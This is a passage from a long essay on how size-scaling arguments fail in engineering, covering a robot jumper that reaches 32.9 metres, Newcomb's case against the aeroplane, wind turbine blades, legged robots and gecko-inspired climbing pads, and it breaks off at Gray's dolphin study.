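| Limit | Animal | Machine with an electric motor |
|---|---|---|
| Work of one stroke | About 200 J per kg of muscle | No limit, since turns add up |
| Power during the push | About 200 W per kg of muscle | About 2,000 W per kg of motor |
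| Energy the spring can hold | About 7,000 J per kg of tendon | About 7,000 J per kg of latex rubber |

The figure of 200 joules per kilogram is generous to animals, at nearly three times the 71 used for running in the previous section, so a machine that exceeds it also exceeds the running figure.

If a motor of mass *m*ₘ can supply *e*ₘ joules per kilogram, and a spring of mass *m*ₛ can hold *e*ₛ, the energy available for each kilogram of jumper is roughly

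min(*m*ₘ*e*ₘ, *m*ₛ*e*ₛ) / (*m*ₘ + *m*ₛ + *m*ₗ)

where *m*ₗ is the mass of the linkage that carries the force to the ground. In an animal, the muscle runs out first. The best spring is one that can just hold a full stroke, which takes 200/7,000, or 29 grams of spring for every kilogram of muscle. Any more would be dead weight. Measured values in animals run from 25 to 60 grams. In a machine, the motor can go on winding for as long as the spring can take more energy, so extra spring keeps adding height. The best jumping machine should therefore be mostly spring, which no animal is.

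Hawkes and colleagues built a jumper about 30 centimetres tall on this principle. A 10-gram motor with 1000:1 gearing winds a line around a spindle, and the line squeezes a 12.4-gram spring. Rubber holds far more energy per kilogram than most materials, but only when stretched, and the frame that stretches it adds weight. In the team's simulations, a rubber spring with a passive frame stored 1,638 joules per kilogram, and a bow made only of carbon fibre stored 1,313. Stretching rubber between carbon-fibre bows, so that the frame stored energy too, raised the figure to 1,922 joules per kilogram.

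The spring's nearly constant resistance also helped, because it suits a geared motor that pulls with nearly constant force. The spring stored 24.2 joules over the 20.3 centimetres that the motor compressed it. If its resistance had risen steadily from zero to the same peak of about 130 newtons, it would have stored around 13 joules over that distance.

### From 24.2 joules to 32.9 metres

Winding takes about two minutes, so the motor supplies an average of 0.2 watts. Even on a generous estimate, ten grams of muscle could do at most 2 joules of work in one stroke. The motor delivers twelve times as much through repeated turns. The spring then releases the energy in 9 milliseconds, at an average of about 2,700 watts.

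| Stage | Energy | Energy per kilogram | Equivalent height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, counting only motor and spring (22.5 g) | 24.2 J | 1,075 J/kg | 110 m |
| Stored, counting the whole jumper (30.4 g) | 24.2 J | 796 J/kg | 81 m |
| Upward motion at take-off, at 28 m/s | 11.9 J | 392 J/kg | 40 m |
| Top of the jump | 9.8 J | 322 J/kg | 32.9 m |

The first two rows differ because the spring must also lift 7.9 grams of battery, release mechanism, nose cone and other parts that store no energy. About half the energy is then lost between release and free flight. Some goes into sideways motion as the bows straighten. More is lost to vibration and heat when the fast-moving top of the jumper jerks its stationary foot off the ground. The design reduces this loss by keeping the foot light and putting the motor and battery at the top.

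Air resistance accounts for the last step. Hawkes and colleagues say it takes about 25 per cent of the energy, although the table implies 18 per cent. They report the take-off speed as "over 28" metres per second, and a speed of 29.3 would make the two percentages agree. The height is better established, because it is the average of three jumps with a spread of 0.7 metres. It represents about 40 per cent of the energy in the spring.

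For comparison, Hawkes and colleagues list jumps of 2.25 metres for the galago, or bush baby, and 3.7 and 3.8 metres for the two best earlier robots with electric motors. Those robots stored 100 and 115 joules per kilogram of motor, spring and linkage, less than the 170 the team calculates for the best animals, but animals carry much more weight that takes no part in the jump.

### Why two models give different crossover sizes

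Hawkes and colleagues also calculated that a spring helps an animal if its leg stroke, the distance the body rises between a full crouch and standing, is less than about 1 metre. Few animals have a longer stroke, so by this estimate a dog would jump higher with a catapult, whereas Sutton and colleagues estimate that it would jump only about a third as high as it does without one.

Most of the difference comes from how much energy the muscle puts into the spring in each model. In Hawkes and colleagues' main model, the muscle can store its whole 200 joules per kilogram. If it can do only 71 joules of work per kilogram and stores only 28 per cent of that, the spring gets 20 joules per kilogram, a tenth as much. In their model, the energy from direct drive grows with the duration of the push, which grows as the leg stroke to the power of 2/3. Direct drive therefore needs a tenth of the time to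 match the spring, and so about a thirtieth of the leg stroke, which brings the crossover down from 1 metre to about 3 centimetres. Taylor and colleagues' leg measurements on locusts weighing just over a gram imply a push of about 2.6 centimetres. This rough calculation therefore puts the crossover in animals of a few grams, close to Sutton and colleagues' 2.5 grams.

One of the paper's referees raised this problem in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, objecting that the model leaves out the losses that stop a muscle from putting all its energy into a spring. The team replied that animals get only 30 to 50 per cent of the muscle's energy, but they count this shortfall among later losses, and their crossover figure does not include it. So for animals, Sutton and colleagues' estimate is the better guide.

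Hawkes and colleagues estimate that a spring helps a machine jump higher until the machine is about 100 metres in size. A motor with enough gearing can fully load any spring, and a constant-force spring stores nearly all the motor's work. In theory, then, every robot of a practical size jumps higher with a spring.

The models also give different predictions for the smallest jumpers. Ilton and colleagues concluded that springs lose performance as they shrink, which would explain why fleas take off more slowly than larger catapult insects. Hawkes and colleagues reply that this result came from shrinking the projectile while keeping the catapult the same size. When an animal shrinks, its spring shrinks with it, and the energy per kilogram stays constant. One referee was unconvinced, since the springs in the animals that Ilton and colleagues studied are part of the jumper. The scaling argument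 supports Hawkes and colleagues as long as small and large insects use the same material. If smaller insects need stiffer materials, as Ilton and colleagues think, geometric similarity no longer applies and the argument does not resolve the disagreement.

### The next limit

Getting round the work limit left the jumper with a new one, the energy that a spring and its supports can hold. If the spring were so large that the motor's mass no longer mattered, the energy per kilogram would approach

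*e*ₛ*e*ₗ / (*e*ₛ + *e*ₗ)

where *e*ₗ is the energy that a kilogram of linkage can pass to the ground. With 7,000 joules per kilogram for the rubber and 2,650 for the linkage, this comes to 1,922, equivalent to a jump of 196 metres without any losses.

When a referee asked whether 30 metres was the limit, Hawkes and colleagues simulated improved versions of their machine. An infinitely large spring would raise the jump height by 17 per cent, to 38.6 metres. Making the whole jumper ten times as long would reduce the effect of air resistance and raise the height by 19 per cent, to 39.1 metres. Such a machine would be 3 metres tall and weigh about 30 kilograms. Even if both gains were available at once, the jump would be about 46 metres.

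These percentages are less certain than the principle behind them. In an earlier draft, the gain from a larger spring was only 9 per cent, partly because the team counted the gearbox as part of the linkage instead of the motor. The 2,650 for the linkage comes from their own jumper and is not a material constant, so a lighter linkage would raise the ceiling. They also see little room to reduce the loss at take-off, the largest in the account, but that judgement covers only designs they could think of.

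The limit also assumes that a solid spring stores the energy. Propane holds about 10 million joules per kilogram, and compressed carbon dioxide in a light tank about 250,000, compared with 7,000 for rubber. Robots have jumped using both, and a compressed-gas machine held the previous record at 10 metres. The strong structure needed to hold the gas and turn its pressure into motion cancels most of the advantage, but the analysis of springs doesn't show how much of it a better design could recover.

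### What the referees thought was unsurprising

The first version of the paper described a 26-metre jump, and the referees admired the machine more than the science. One called it "un-surprising engineering", because using a geared motor to load a spring slowly was a familiar idea. Another pointed to earlier robots that used winches and clutches in the same way, and asked what new insight people could gain from the model. A third said that a jumper with a ratchet could in theory go almost arbitrarily high, limited only by the spring's energy per unit of mass.

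The team rewrote the paper around that remark. A team member describes the jumper's development in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Engineered jumpers overcome biological limits via work multiplication*. The first prototype was a carbon-fibre rod with washers, duct tape and many rubber bands, loaded by hand, and it rose 8 to 10 metres. Later versions reached 12, 15 and 26 metres. The main lesson from the original model was to reduce losses. The new model showed that the spring should outweigh the motor. Adding rubber to the carbon-fibre bows, an undergraduate's idea, then raised the jump height to 32 metres.

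The referees were right that the principle was old, but its age makes the history more useful to a forecaster. Hawkes and colleagues replied that other groups had tried for years to maximise jump height, gaining a few per cent at a time and reaching less than 4 metres. Someone who extended that trend would have expected perhaps 5 metres next. The energy calculation, which anyone could have done with published values for rubber, would have put the limit above 100 metres. The performance of the best machines so far depends on how hard people have tried as well as on what physics allows.

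### The cost in time and control

Hawkes and colleagues' jumper is built only to jump. It takes two minutes to wind, carries enough battery for about ten jumps and can't adjust its push once the latch opens. They acknowledge that they gave up the adaptability of animals for height. A motor with twice the mass would roughly halve the winding time but make the jumper heavier.

Locusts face a similar problem. Their springs recoil too fast for the nervous system to correct the push, so Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when the ground bends, filming locusts as they jumped from thin wooden boards that stuck out like diving boards. When the board was less stiff than the locust's legs, the locust took off more slowly, because some of its energy went into bending the board. The direction of the jump did not change.

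A robot that has to do more than jump gains less from a catapult. *Pinto* (Xu, Yan and Yim, 2024) describes a 450-gram robot that leaps from the ground onto a tree trunk. Most robots with a latched spring disconnect the motor when they release the spring, so they can't control the leg in the air. Pinto's motors stay connected to its legs through the springs, so it can fold its legs after take-off and get ready to grip the bark. Its jumps averaged 1.42 joules with latched springs, only 11 per cent more than the 1.28 joules it averaged with rigid links in their place, and took 22 per cent longer. It still often failed to hold on to the tree, because it couldn't correct for variations between jumps.

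Xu and colleagues also doubt the assumption by Hawkes and colleagues that a motor's power per kilogram is the same at every size. In surveys of motors, smaller ones produce less torque for their mass and waste a larger share of their energy as heat. Small robots that drive their legs directly should therefore jump lower than larger ones of the same design, and winding up a spring should help them more than the constant-power assumption suggests.

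These results change the conclusion about the previous section's claim that a 30-kilogram robot could jump 2 metres from a standstill. The jump takes 588 joules. If the robot turned 40 per cent of its spring's energy into height, as Hawkes and colleagues' jumper did, the spring would have to store 1,470 joules. A spring of their type that stored this much would weigh about 0.8 kilograms. A 50-watt motor could wind it in half a minute, so neither the motor's power nor the work of a single stroke rules out the jump. If the robot had to jump once a second, its motors would have to supply 1,470 watts on average, and a spring would not reduce that figure.

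## Checking whether the argument assumes a fixed shape: aircraft, wind turbines and legged robots

An argument from size usually tacitly assumes that the larger machine has the same shape as the smaller one and works at the same speed. Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane is the best-known example, and his own text contains most of what a reader needs to find the mistake.

### Newcomb's two machines

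In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine*, Newcomb (1901) compared two flying machines that were identical except that one was twice the scale of the other. The larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, and he estimated that its engine gives more than four times the horsepower but less than eight. He concluded that every increase in size makes flight harder, so the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed. He expected a watchmaker to build it and thought it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. The sizes of flying animals seemed to support this, since none is larger than the condor, which has trouble taking off after a large meal.

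Newcomb made the case again in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, according to Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), and then in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). The book adds the example of an inventor who makes a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry one button around a room. A copy twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much but can hold up only four times the total weight, so it might carry two or three buttons but never more than four. Newcomb thought he had proved that long-distance human flight was impossible as thoroughly as anyone could prove a fact of physics. The Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk eight weeks after the *Independent* article.

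He applied the same law to airships and reached the opposite conclusion. A balloon floats on the air it displaces, so its lift grows with volume, as its weight does, while its resistance at a given speed grows only with surface. He recommended a ship at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long. The great airships of the 1930s came fairly close to those proportions, so he could apply scaling correctly.

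### The missing speed

The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ρ*v*²*SC*

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its tilt to the airflow. In level flight, lift equals weight, so a craft of mass *m* needs a speed of

*v* = √(2*mg*/(ρ*SC*))

The speed an aircraft needs to stay up depends on its wing loading, *m*/*S*, the mass carried per unit of wing area. Under geometric similarity, mass grows as length cubed and wing area as length squared, so wing loading grows in proportion to length and the required speed grows as the square root of length. Newcomb's machine, doubled in length, has to fly 1.41 times as fast. At that speed each square metre of wing lifts twice as much, so four times the area lifts eight times the weight.

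An aircraft needs a forward push equal to its air resistance to keep moving, and that resistance is a fixed fraction of its weight for a given shape and tilt. Power is force times speed, so the power needed per kilogram also grows as the square root of length.

| Length multiplied by | Weight | Wing area | Wing loading | Speed needed | Power needed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
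| 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Newcomb's limit of four buttons assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. The doubled machine could carry eight if it flew faster, which would take about 11 times the engine power.

Newcomb knew that speed mattered. His chapter in *Side-lights on Astronomy* explains that a tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and that one ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second. A few pages later he states his law of size as a law of nature but leaves out speed.

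Engineers of the time used this relationship. Octave Chanute (1894) noted in *Progress in Flying Machines* that a small wing at high speed carries as much as a large wing at low speed. A swallow has about 1.4 kilograms of body to each square metre of wing, and a male duck about 11. Treating the wings as flat planes at the same angle, Chanute calculated that the swallow must fly at 10 metres per second and the duck at 30. The required speed rises with the square root of the weight per square metre, so the duck, with eight times the swallow's, must fly nearly three times as fast. Wilbur Wright also took the point for granted in a lecture he gave in the same month as Newcomb's *McClure's* article. In a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, he said that people already knew how to build wings that would carry themselves and an engine, given enough speed.

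### What the engine has to supply

Including speed in the argument still leaves a limit on size, but the limit now comes from the engine. With each doubling of length, the power needed per kilogram rises by 41 per cent, while on Newcomb's own figures the power an engine supplies per kilogram falls by up to half. Above some size, the engine therefore cannot supply enough power. That size depends on the engine's power-to-weight ratio, which Newcomb never gave a figure for.

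In 1890 the lightest steam engines weighed about 60 pounds per horsepower, or 27 watts per kilogram. Four years later Octave Chanute could cite one by Hiram Maxim that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower, or about 205 watts per kilogram. From tests of models, Chanute estimated that an aeroplane could support 100 pounds per horsepower and that half of that weight could go to the engine, so an engine of 50 pounds per horsepower might just do. To leave a margin, he spoke of success with engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower.

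The Wrights' engine was at the upper end of that range, giving about 12 horsepower for a weight of about 180 pounds. The whole Flyer, with its pilot, weighed about 340 kilograms. Orville Wright's telegram home, reprinted in *The Achievement of Flight*, gave its airspeed as 31 miles per hour, or 14 metres per second. Lanchester (1914), in *The Flying-Machine from an Engineering Standpoint*, put the air resistance of a Wright machine at 12 per cent of its weight. For the Flyer that would be 400 newtons, which would take 5,600 watts, or 7.5 horsepower, to overcome at that speed. The propellers and their chains therefore had to pass on at least 62 per cent of the engine's output. Lanchester suspected that his resistance figures were too low, so the Flyer probably needed more power than this. At the 1890 engines' weight per horsepower, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly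 as much as the whole loaded Flyer.

Chanute got the speed right but still saw the cube law as a reason to build small. He expected the frame's weight to grow as the cube of its dimensions, leaving less and less weight for the engine. That part of the argument is sound. When wing loading rises with length, so does the bending stress in a wing of the same shape, so a large aircraft needs stronger material or a better structure. A fully loaded Airbus A380 carries about 680 kilograms on each square metre of wing, nearly a hundred times the Flyer's 7. Designers reached this loading over about a century, using light alloys, carbon fibre and hollow wings.

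Flying faster also makes taking off and landing harder. Newcomb asked of the aviator, "How is he ever going to stop?" Lanchester calculated that an aeroplane built for 120 miles per hour would have to reach about 80 before it left the ground, which meant a straight run of about 300 yards on a surface far better than was then customary. Most aircraft have needed runways ever since. Lanchester thought aeroplanes flew fast mainly to keep their wings to a reasonable size, and because slow machines were hard to keep stable, rather than to save energy. A hovering drone has no forward speed to raise, so it can't get around the bound by flying faster.

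### LeConte's fifty pounds

In 1888, the geologist Joseph LeConte argued in *Popular Science Monthly* that nothing much heavier than 50 pounds could fly. No flying bird weighs much more than that, so he took it to be nature's limit. He thought the same limit applied to machines, because an animal's body is a better machine than any that people can hope to build. A flying machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, so he concluded that it couldn't fly.

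LeConte's second step failed within six years. Chanute estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, while Maxim's engine weighed 8. Birds reach 5 or 6 pounds per horsepower for a few seconds at takeoff, but a machine can take a long run on the ground instead of producing that burst of power.

A weight limit derived from specific power is also very sensitive to the specific power assumed. If the shape stays the same, the power needed per kilogram grows as the square root of length, and so as the sixth root of weight. Doubling the power available per kilogram therefore raises the maximum weight 64 times. LeConte's limit of 50 pounds would become 3,200, more than four times the weight of the Flyer. If the specific power were only 20 per cent higher than assumed, his limit would triple. The engine figure behind a limit of this type is therefore the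 first thing to check.

### The sheet of new metal

Newcomb wrote in *McClure's* that one discovery might change his mind. If a metal were so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick weighed no more than a ton and was "as stiff as a board", and if it were also strong enough for a light and powerful engine, a machine might carry a man. The sheet has a volume of 20 × 20 × 0.001, or 0.4 cubic metres, so if it weighed a metric ton its density would be 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Aluminium has a density of 2,700, so an aluminium sheet of that size would have weighed 1,080 kilograms. Factories had been making aluminium cheaply for more than a decade, and the Wrights cast their engine's crankcase from it.

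A thin flat sheet could not be stiff enough. A sheet's resistance to bending grows as the cube of its thickness, so a 20-millimetre pine board is more than a thousand times as stiff as a 1-millimetre aluminium sheet. No metal is nearly stiff enough to make up for being that thin. But a wing does not have to be a flat sheet. Chanute had already suggested corrugating thin wood or pasteboard to stiffen it. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden spars and ribs, set one wing nearly two metres above the other, and joined them with struts and wires, so the pair resisted bending like a single very deep beam.

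The sheet is also oddly large, with 400 square metres of surface compared with the Flyer's 47. Newcomb doesn't explain the figure, but a designer who leaves speed out of the calculation will think a large wing is needed.

The Wrights relied on changing the aircraft's shape as well as on flying fast. If Chanute's duck were enlarged to the Flyer's weight without changing its proportions, it would carry about 73 kilograms per square metre of wing and need to fly at about 76 metres per second. The Flyer, with its two long, light wings, carried a tenth as much per square metre and flew at 14 metres per second.

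Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869) concluded that people would not fly until someone discovered a stronger, lighter material. Newcomb later called for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) contrasted those words with a flight from St. Louis to New York in a machine of metal, wood and canvas that had needed no new force or material.

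### Bell's cells

Alexander Graham Bell answered Newcomb by proposing to build larger machines from more small units instead of enlarging a single unit. Newcomb conceded the point in his book, and said that his law covered only machines built "on the same model throughout". He granted that enough humming-birds could carry an excursion party, but asked how anyone would combine their forces.

Bell combined them with a tetrahedron, a pyramid made of four equal triangles. According to the Drachen Foundation (2006), he described the shape in a 1903 paper as braced in three directions, like a solid, rather than two, like a triangle. Each cell was a frame of ten-inch spruce rods with silk on two faces. Ordinary box kites needed extra internal bracing as they grew, so their weight increased faster than their wing area. Scientific American's *Alexander Graham Bell Goes and Flies a Kite* reports that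 tetrahedral cells kept the ratio of weight to wing area nearly constant. Cells that meet at a corner can also share joints and rods, which The Public Domain Review's *Alexander Graham Bell’s Tetrahedral Kites (1903–9)* identifies as the crucial saving.

Four cells joined corner to corner make a tetrahedron with edges twice as long and an empty space in the middle. Four of those make a tetrahedron of 16 cells with edges four times as long. Each doubling of length multiplies both the area of silk and the weight by four, so the weight grows as length squared and the load on each square metre of silk stays the same.

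Bell's *Cygnet* had 3,393 cells. It carried a passenger into the air behind a steamship and was wrecked on landing, according to Boing Boing's *Alexander Graham Bell's awesome kites* (2016), which puts each cell's weight at about an ounce. Together the cells would weigh about 96 kilograms and hold about 190 square metres of silk, or half a kilogram per square metre, the same as a single cell. The ratio can't stay constant as the kite grows, because the rods near the towline carry the pull of all the cells behind them and past some size have to be thicker.

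The wind or the towing ship sets a kite's speed, so Newcomb's law does limit kites, and changing their shape is the only way around it. Aeroplane builders could gain speed with a better engine, so they had little use for thousands of silk cells and the air resistance they added.

### Wind turbine blades

A wind turbine can't control the wind speed, and at any given speed the power its rotor can capture grows with the square of its diameter, because that is how the swept area grows. If the rotor is enlarged without changing its shape, the mass of its blades grows with the cube of the diameter. Doubling the diameter would therefore give four times the power but take eight times the material. Such a rotor is physically possible, but at some size the extra material costs more than the extra electricity earns.

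As in Galileo's beam, the stress from a blade's own weight grows in proportion to its length. The stress from the wind stays the same, because the wind's bending effort at the root and the blade's resistance to bending both grow as length cubed. The stress from weight also reverses direction with every turn of the rotor, roughly a hundred million times over a 25-year working life.

The measured mass of blades has grown more slowly than the cube of their length, and the exponent has fallen as designs improved. In a 2006 cost model, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory put blade mass at about length to the power 2.9 for older designs and 2.5 for more advanced ones. Two public reference designs, which engineers use for simulation, suggest a further fall. The laboratory's 5-megawatt turbine of 2009 has blades 61.5 metres long that weigh 17.7 tonnes. The 15-megawatt turbine published by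 an International Energy Agency group in 2020 has blades 117 metres long that weigh 65 tonnes. If mass grew as the cube of length, they would weigh 122 tonnes. The exponent between the two designs is 2.0, although two paper designs can't establish a trend.

The saving comes partly from carbon fibre in the spars that carry most of the larger blade's bending. Older blades relied on glass there, so the assumption of the same material fails along with the assumption of the same shape. The larger machine also has a lower rated output per square metre of swept area, 332 watts against 401 for the smaller one. Part of the apparent departure from the cube law therefore comes from a change in what the machine does, and a forecaster who uses the exponent should know that it includes this change.

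Turbines have kept growing. In 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Dongfang Electric unveiled a 26-megawatt turbine with a rotor more than 310 metres across, about two and a half times the diameter of the 5-megawatt design.

### Legged robots

Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements for robots in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*. They gathered the dimensions of 50 legged robots, from machines that weigh a few grams to full-sized humanoids such as Atlas and Digit, and fitted how mass grows with size. Their "lower bipeds" are two-legged robots with no torso or with fewer than four moving joints. Leg length is the height of the hip when the robot stands.

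| Group | Robots | Mass grows as leg length to the power | Mass grows as body length to the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bipeds | 10 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Full bipeds | 20 | 1.91 | 2.27 |
| Four-legged | 14 | 2.72 | 3.14 |
| Six-legged | 6 | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| All | 50 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

Geometric similarity predicts an exponent of 3 in both columns. The exponent for bipeds is near 2, so their average density falls as they get taller. The exponent for four-legged robots is close to 3 when size is measured by body length, and the two columns differ because larger robots have longer legs relative to their bodies. Oke and colleagues suggest that the biped exponent is low because a walking robot's computer does not have to grow with its body, large motors perform better than small ones, and small robots are hard to build. Much of the effect may therefore come from tiny robots being heavy for their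 size. If so, the trend may not continue above human size.

The difference matters because it changes the torque, or turning effort, that a joint's motor must supply. A leg of length *L* that holds up a mass *m* must resist a torque of about *mgL*. The torque needed to swing the leg also grows as *mL*, because the leg's resistance to turning grows as *mL*² and a walker that swings like a pendulum needs an angular acceleration that falls as 1/*L*. Torque therefore grows as *L*⁴ if mass grows as *L*³, and as *L*³ if mass grows as *L*².

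To test this, Oke and colleagues simulated two simple walkers, each with a single motor at the hip. Zippy has legs 2.5 centimetres long and weighs 25 grams, while Mugatu has legs 15.3 centimetres long and weighs 900 grams. They scaled each design to leg lengths between 2 centimetres and 1.2 metres under both mass rules, and tuned the motor by hand to find the least torque that kept the robot walking. When mass grew as the cube of leg length, torque grew as leg length to the power 3.90 for Zippy and 4.07 for Mugatu. When mass grew as the square, the exponents were 2.92 and 3.49. Mugatu's 3.49 is about halfway between the predicted exponents of 3 and 4, so the *L*³ rule is less exact than the derivation suggests.

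Walking speed grew as the square root of leg length under both mass rules, as the formula for the top speed of a walk predicts. But Zippy was faster than Mugatu at every size. Their difference in relative speed came from their feet and control, not from Zippy's small size.

The choice of mass rule matters a lot when scaling over a wide range. Scaled up to one-metre legs, Zippy would weigh about 1,660 kilograms if its mass grew as the cube of leg length, and about 41 kilograms if it grew as the square. Only the second is a believable weight for a humanoid.

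Galileo's limit on legs still applies when the mass exponent is lower. If leg structure is a fixed share of a robot's mass, a lighter robot of the same height has thinner legs, so the stress from standing still rises in proportion to length whatever the exponent. At the size of a person, that stress is far below what aluminium can bear, so torque becomes a problem long before strength does.

A humanoid 1.2 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms would need 16 times the joint torque at double the height if its mass grew as the cube of its height, to 280 kilograms. An argument that it can't be doubled in height for this reason therefore assumes a fixed shape. If its mass grew as the square of its height, the pattern among existing bipeds, it would weigh about 140 kilograms and need 8 times the torque. In the studies that Oke and colleagues cite, the torque of electric motors grows as length to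 a power between 3 and 5, so motors twice as large might supply 8 to 32 times as much. Even the weakest of those would be enough for the 140-kilogram robot, but only some would be enough for the 280-kilogram one. Leg length also explains only 59 per cent of the variation in mass among full-sized bipeds. Adding up the weights of the actual motors, batteries and frame would give a firmer bound than either exponent.

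## Checking numbers borrowed from animals: sticky pads, dolphins and insect wings

LeConte set his 50-pound limit on flying machines by looking at the heaviest birds. Biologists now have far better data on animals, but any limit based on living species has the same weakness. It reflects which bodies have evolved, and every animal inherits most of its body plan from its ancestors, while an engineer can start from a different plan. Cutkosky (2015), in *Climbing with adhesion*, warns designers that "natural selection is not engineering optimization", since a feature that does no harm can persist for generations without being the best solution.

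### How much sticky pad would a person need?

Geckos, tree frogs, spiders and many insects climb smooth surfaces with adhesive pads on their feet. The force a pad can hold is its adhesive strength (force per unit area) times its area. An animal scaled up equally in every dimension gains weight faster than pad area (the square-cube law). A 100-gram gecko weighs about ten million times as much as a tiny mite, so if it had the mite's proportions and equally sticky pads, its pads could hold about 200 times less force relative to its weight.

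Labonte, Clemente and colleagues, in *Extreme positive allometry of animal adhesive pads and the size limits* (2016), compared pad areas in 225 species weighing from about 20 micrograms to 200 grams. Pad area grew as body mass to the power 1.02, almost exactly in proportion to weight, so pads cover a much larger share of a gecko's skin than of a mite's. Extending the fitted line to a person of 80 kilograms gives 0.81 square metres of pad, about two fifths of the body's surface. According to a University of Cambridge press release, a person would need this much pad, or shoes in European size 145, to walk up a wall.

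The data don't support the word "need". An 80-kilogram person weighs 784 newtons, so the line amounts to a rule that climbing animals have about ten square centimetres of pad per newton of body weight, which may be far more than it takes to hold them still. A gecko can easily hang from one of its twenty toes, according to Cutkosky. It also has to run, and to cling to rough and dusty surfaces.

The estimate also assumes that pads are equally sticky at every size, but the same paper contains evidence against this. In 17 species of tree frog, the force per unit of pad area rose in proportion to body mass to the power 0.3, enough to make up for pad area growing more slowly than weight. Nobody had established how the larger frogs produced more force per unit area.

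The fitted line depends on the statistical method. Related species resemble one another because they share ancestors, so they aren't independent evidence. When Labonte and colleagues allowed for this, the exponent fell from 1.02 to 0.78. Extending the second line to 80 kilograms gives about 230 square centimetres, a thirty-fifth of the first figure. They read the difference as a sign that ancestry makes it hard for close relatives to evolve much larger pads. Neither line shows whether a pad of a given size would hold a person, and both must be extended to 400 times the mass of the heaviest animal in the data.

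### A climber on hand-sized pads

People had already climbed glass on small pads more than a year before the estimate appeared. Science News' *Springs bring gecko stickiness to human scale* reports that Elliot Hawkes of Stanford University, who later led the work on the 32.9-metre jumper, climbed a 3.6-metre glass wall in 2014. He weighed 70 kilograms, and the 2026 review *Terrestrial Bioinspired Robots* gives the pad area as 140 square centimetres per hand. Cosmos' *How a human can climb like a gecko* calls Hawkes the first person to do this, but Live Science's *Gecko Tech* describes an earlier demonstration by the US Department of Defense, in which a 99-kilogram man carrying a 23-kilogram pack climbed 7.6 metres of glass.

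With both of Hawkes's pads on the wall, each square centimetre carried about 2.5 newtons, some 25 times what the animals' rule allows. While he moved one pad, the load on the other doubled to about 5 newtons per square centimetre.

The adhesive consists of silicone rubber wedges about 80 micrometres tall. Only their tips touch the glass until a load pulls them sideways. They then bend over and lie against the glass, close enough for van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, to hold them. On its page *Human Climbing*, Stanford's Biomimetics and Dexterous Manipulation Lab says that this material is considerably weaker than the gecko's at microscopic scale but loses very little of its strength as the area grows. By contrast, a gecko's whole foot holds much less per square centimetre than a small group of its hairs.

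*Scaling and biomechanics of surface attachment in climbing animals* (Labonte and Federle, 2015) explains why large pads usually hold less per unit area than small ones. If the load spreads evenly, the whole pad resists at once and the force grows with area. If the pad peels like sticky tape, only a narrow strip at the edge resists, and the force grows with the width of that strip. A peeling pad ten times as long and ten times as wide therefore holds ten times as much instead of a hundred times.

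Large pads tend to peel because surfaces are never perfectly flat and loads are never perfectly even. When an overloaded patch lets go, its load shifts at once to neighbouring patches that are already near their limit, and the failure spreads across the pad. Tests on small samples miss this. Perricone and colleagues describe a "gecko tape" of tiny plastic pillars whose makers reasoned that 200 square centimetres, roughly the area of two palms, could hold an average person. The area was about right, but they had only enough tape to hang up a toy. A large sheet would have needed some way to share the load.

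The Stanford pad shares the load among 24 tiles, each pulled by its own tendon and spring. The tiles are the size of postage stamps, small enough for each to settle flat against the glass. With ordinary springs, a tile sitting slightly out of place might stretch its spring by 3 millimetres when the average is 2. That tile would carry 50% more than the average load. If tiles fail at 40 newtons, it would fail when the average load was only 27, and its load would shift to the other tiles, which could then fail in turn. The Stanford springs soften as they stretch until their force hardly changes, so an extra millimetre adds almost no force and every tile carries about 35 newtons.

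The 24 tiles in one pad can together hold 840 newtons. Hawkes weighed about 690, so one pad could support him with roughly a fifth to spare, a much smaller margin than the gecko's. Cutkosky compares this equal sharing of the load to the pivoting bars that let a team of oxen pull one cart evenly. Such bars become heavy and complicated when they have many branches, a problem the springs avoid.

The formula in the animal estimate, force equals strength times area, also applies to the device, but the assumption that a large climber's pads carry no more weight per square centimetre than a small animal's does not. The device also doesn't have to fit on the skin or hang from the arms, because cables carry the climber's weight from the pads to his feet. The limit does hold for the gecko's own design, which Cutkosky says cannot practically be scaled up to human size unchanged.

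The pads can't do much of what a gecko does. They work on glass, metal, plastic panels and varnished wood, but only if these are smooth and clean, and they don't work on brick or concrete. Popular Science's *Scale A Glass Wall With Gecko-Inspired Adhesive On Your Hands* gives a climbing speed of several feet in 90 seconds, while a gecko runs up a wall at about a metre per second. Adhesives also hold less on robots than in bench tests. *Gecko-Inspired Controllable Adhesive*, a 2024 review, gives the example of Stickybot, a climbing robot whose feet should hold 5 kilograms according to bench measurements. The robot weighs only 0.3 kilograms because its feet don't meet the wall squarely or load evenly.

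### Gray's dolphins

In the pad estimate, animals seemed to show that something was impossible, but the zoologist James Gray had evidence of an animal doing something his calculation ruled out. *Studies in Animal Locomotion VI. The Propulsive Powers of the Dolphin* (Gray, 1936) describes a dolphin that overtook a ship in the Indian Ocean. It passed from stern to bow, 136 feet, in just under seven seconds while the ship made 8.5 knots, so it was swimming at about 20 knots, or 10 metres per second.

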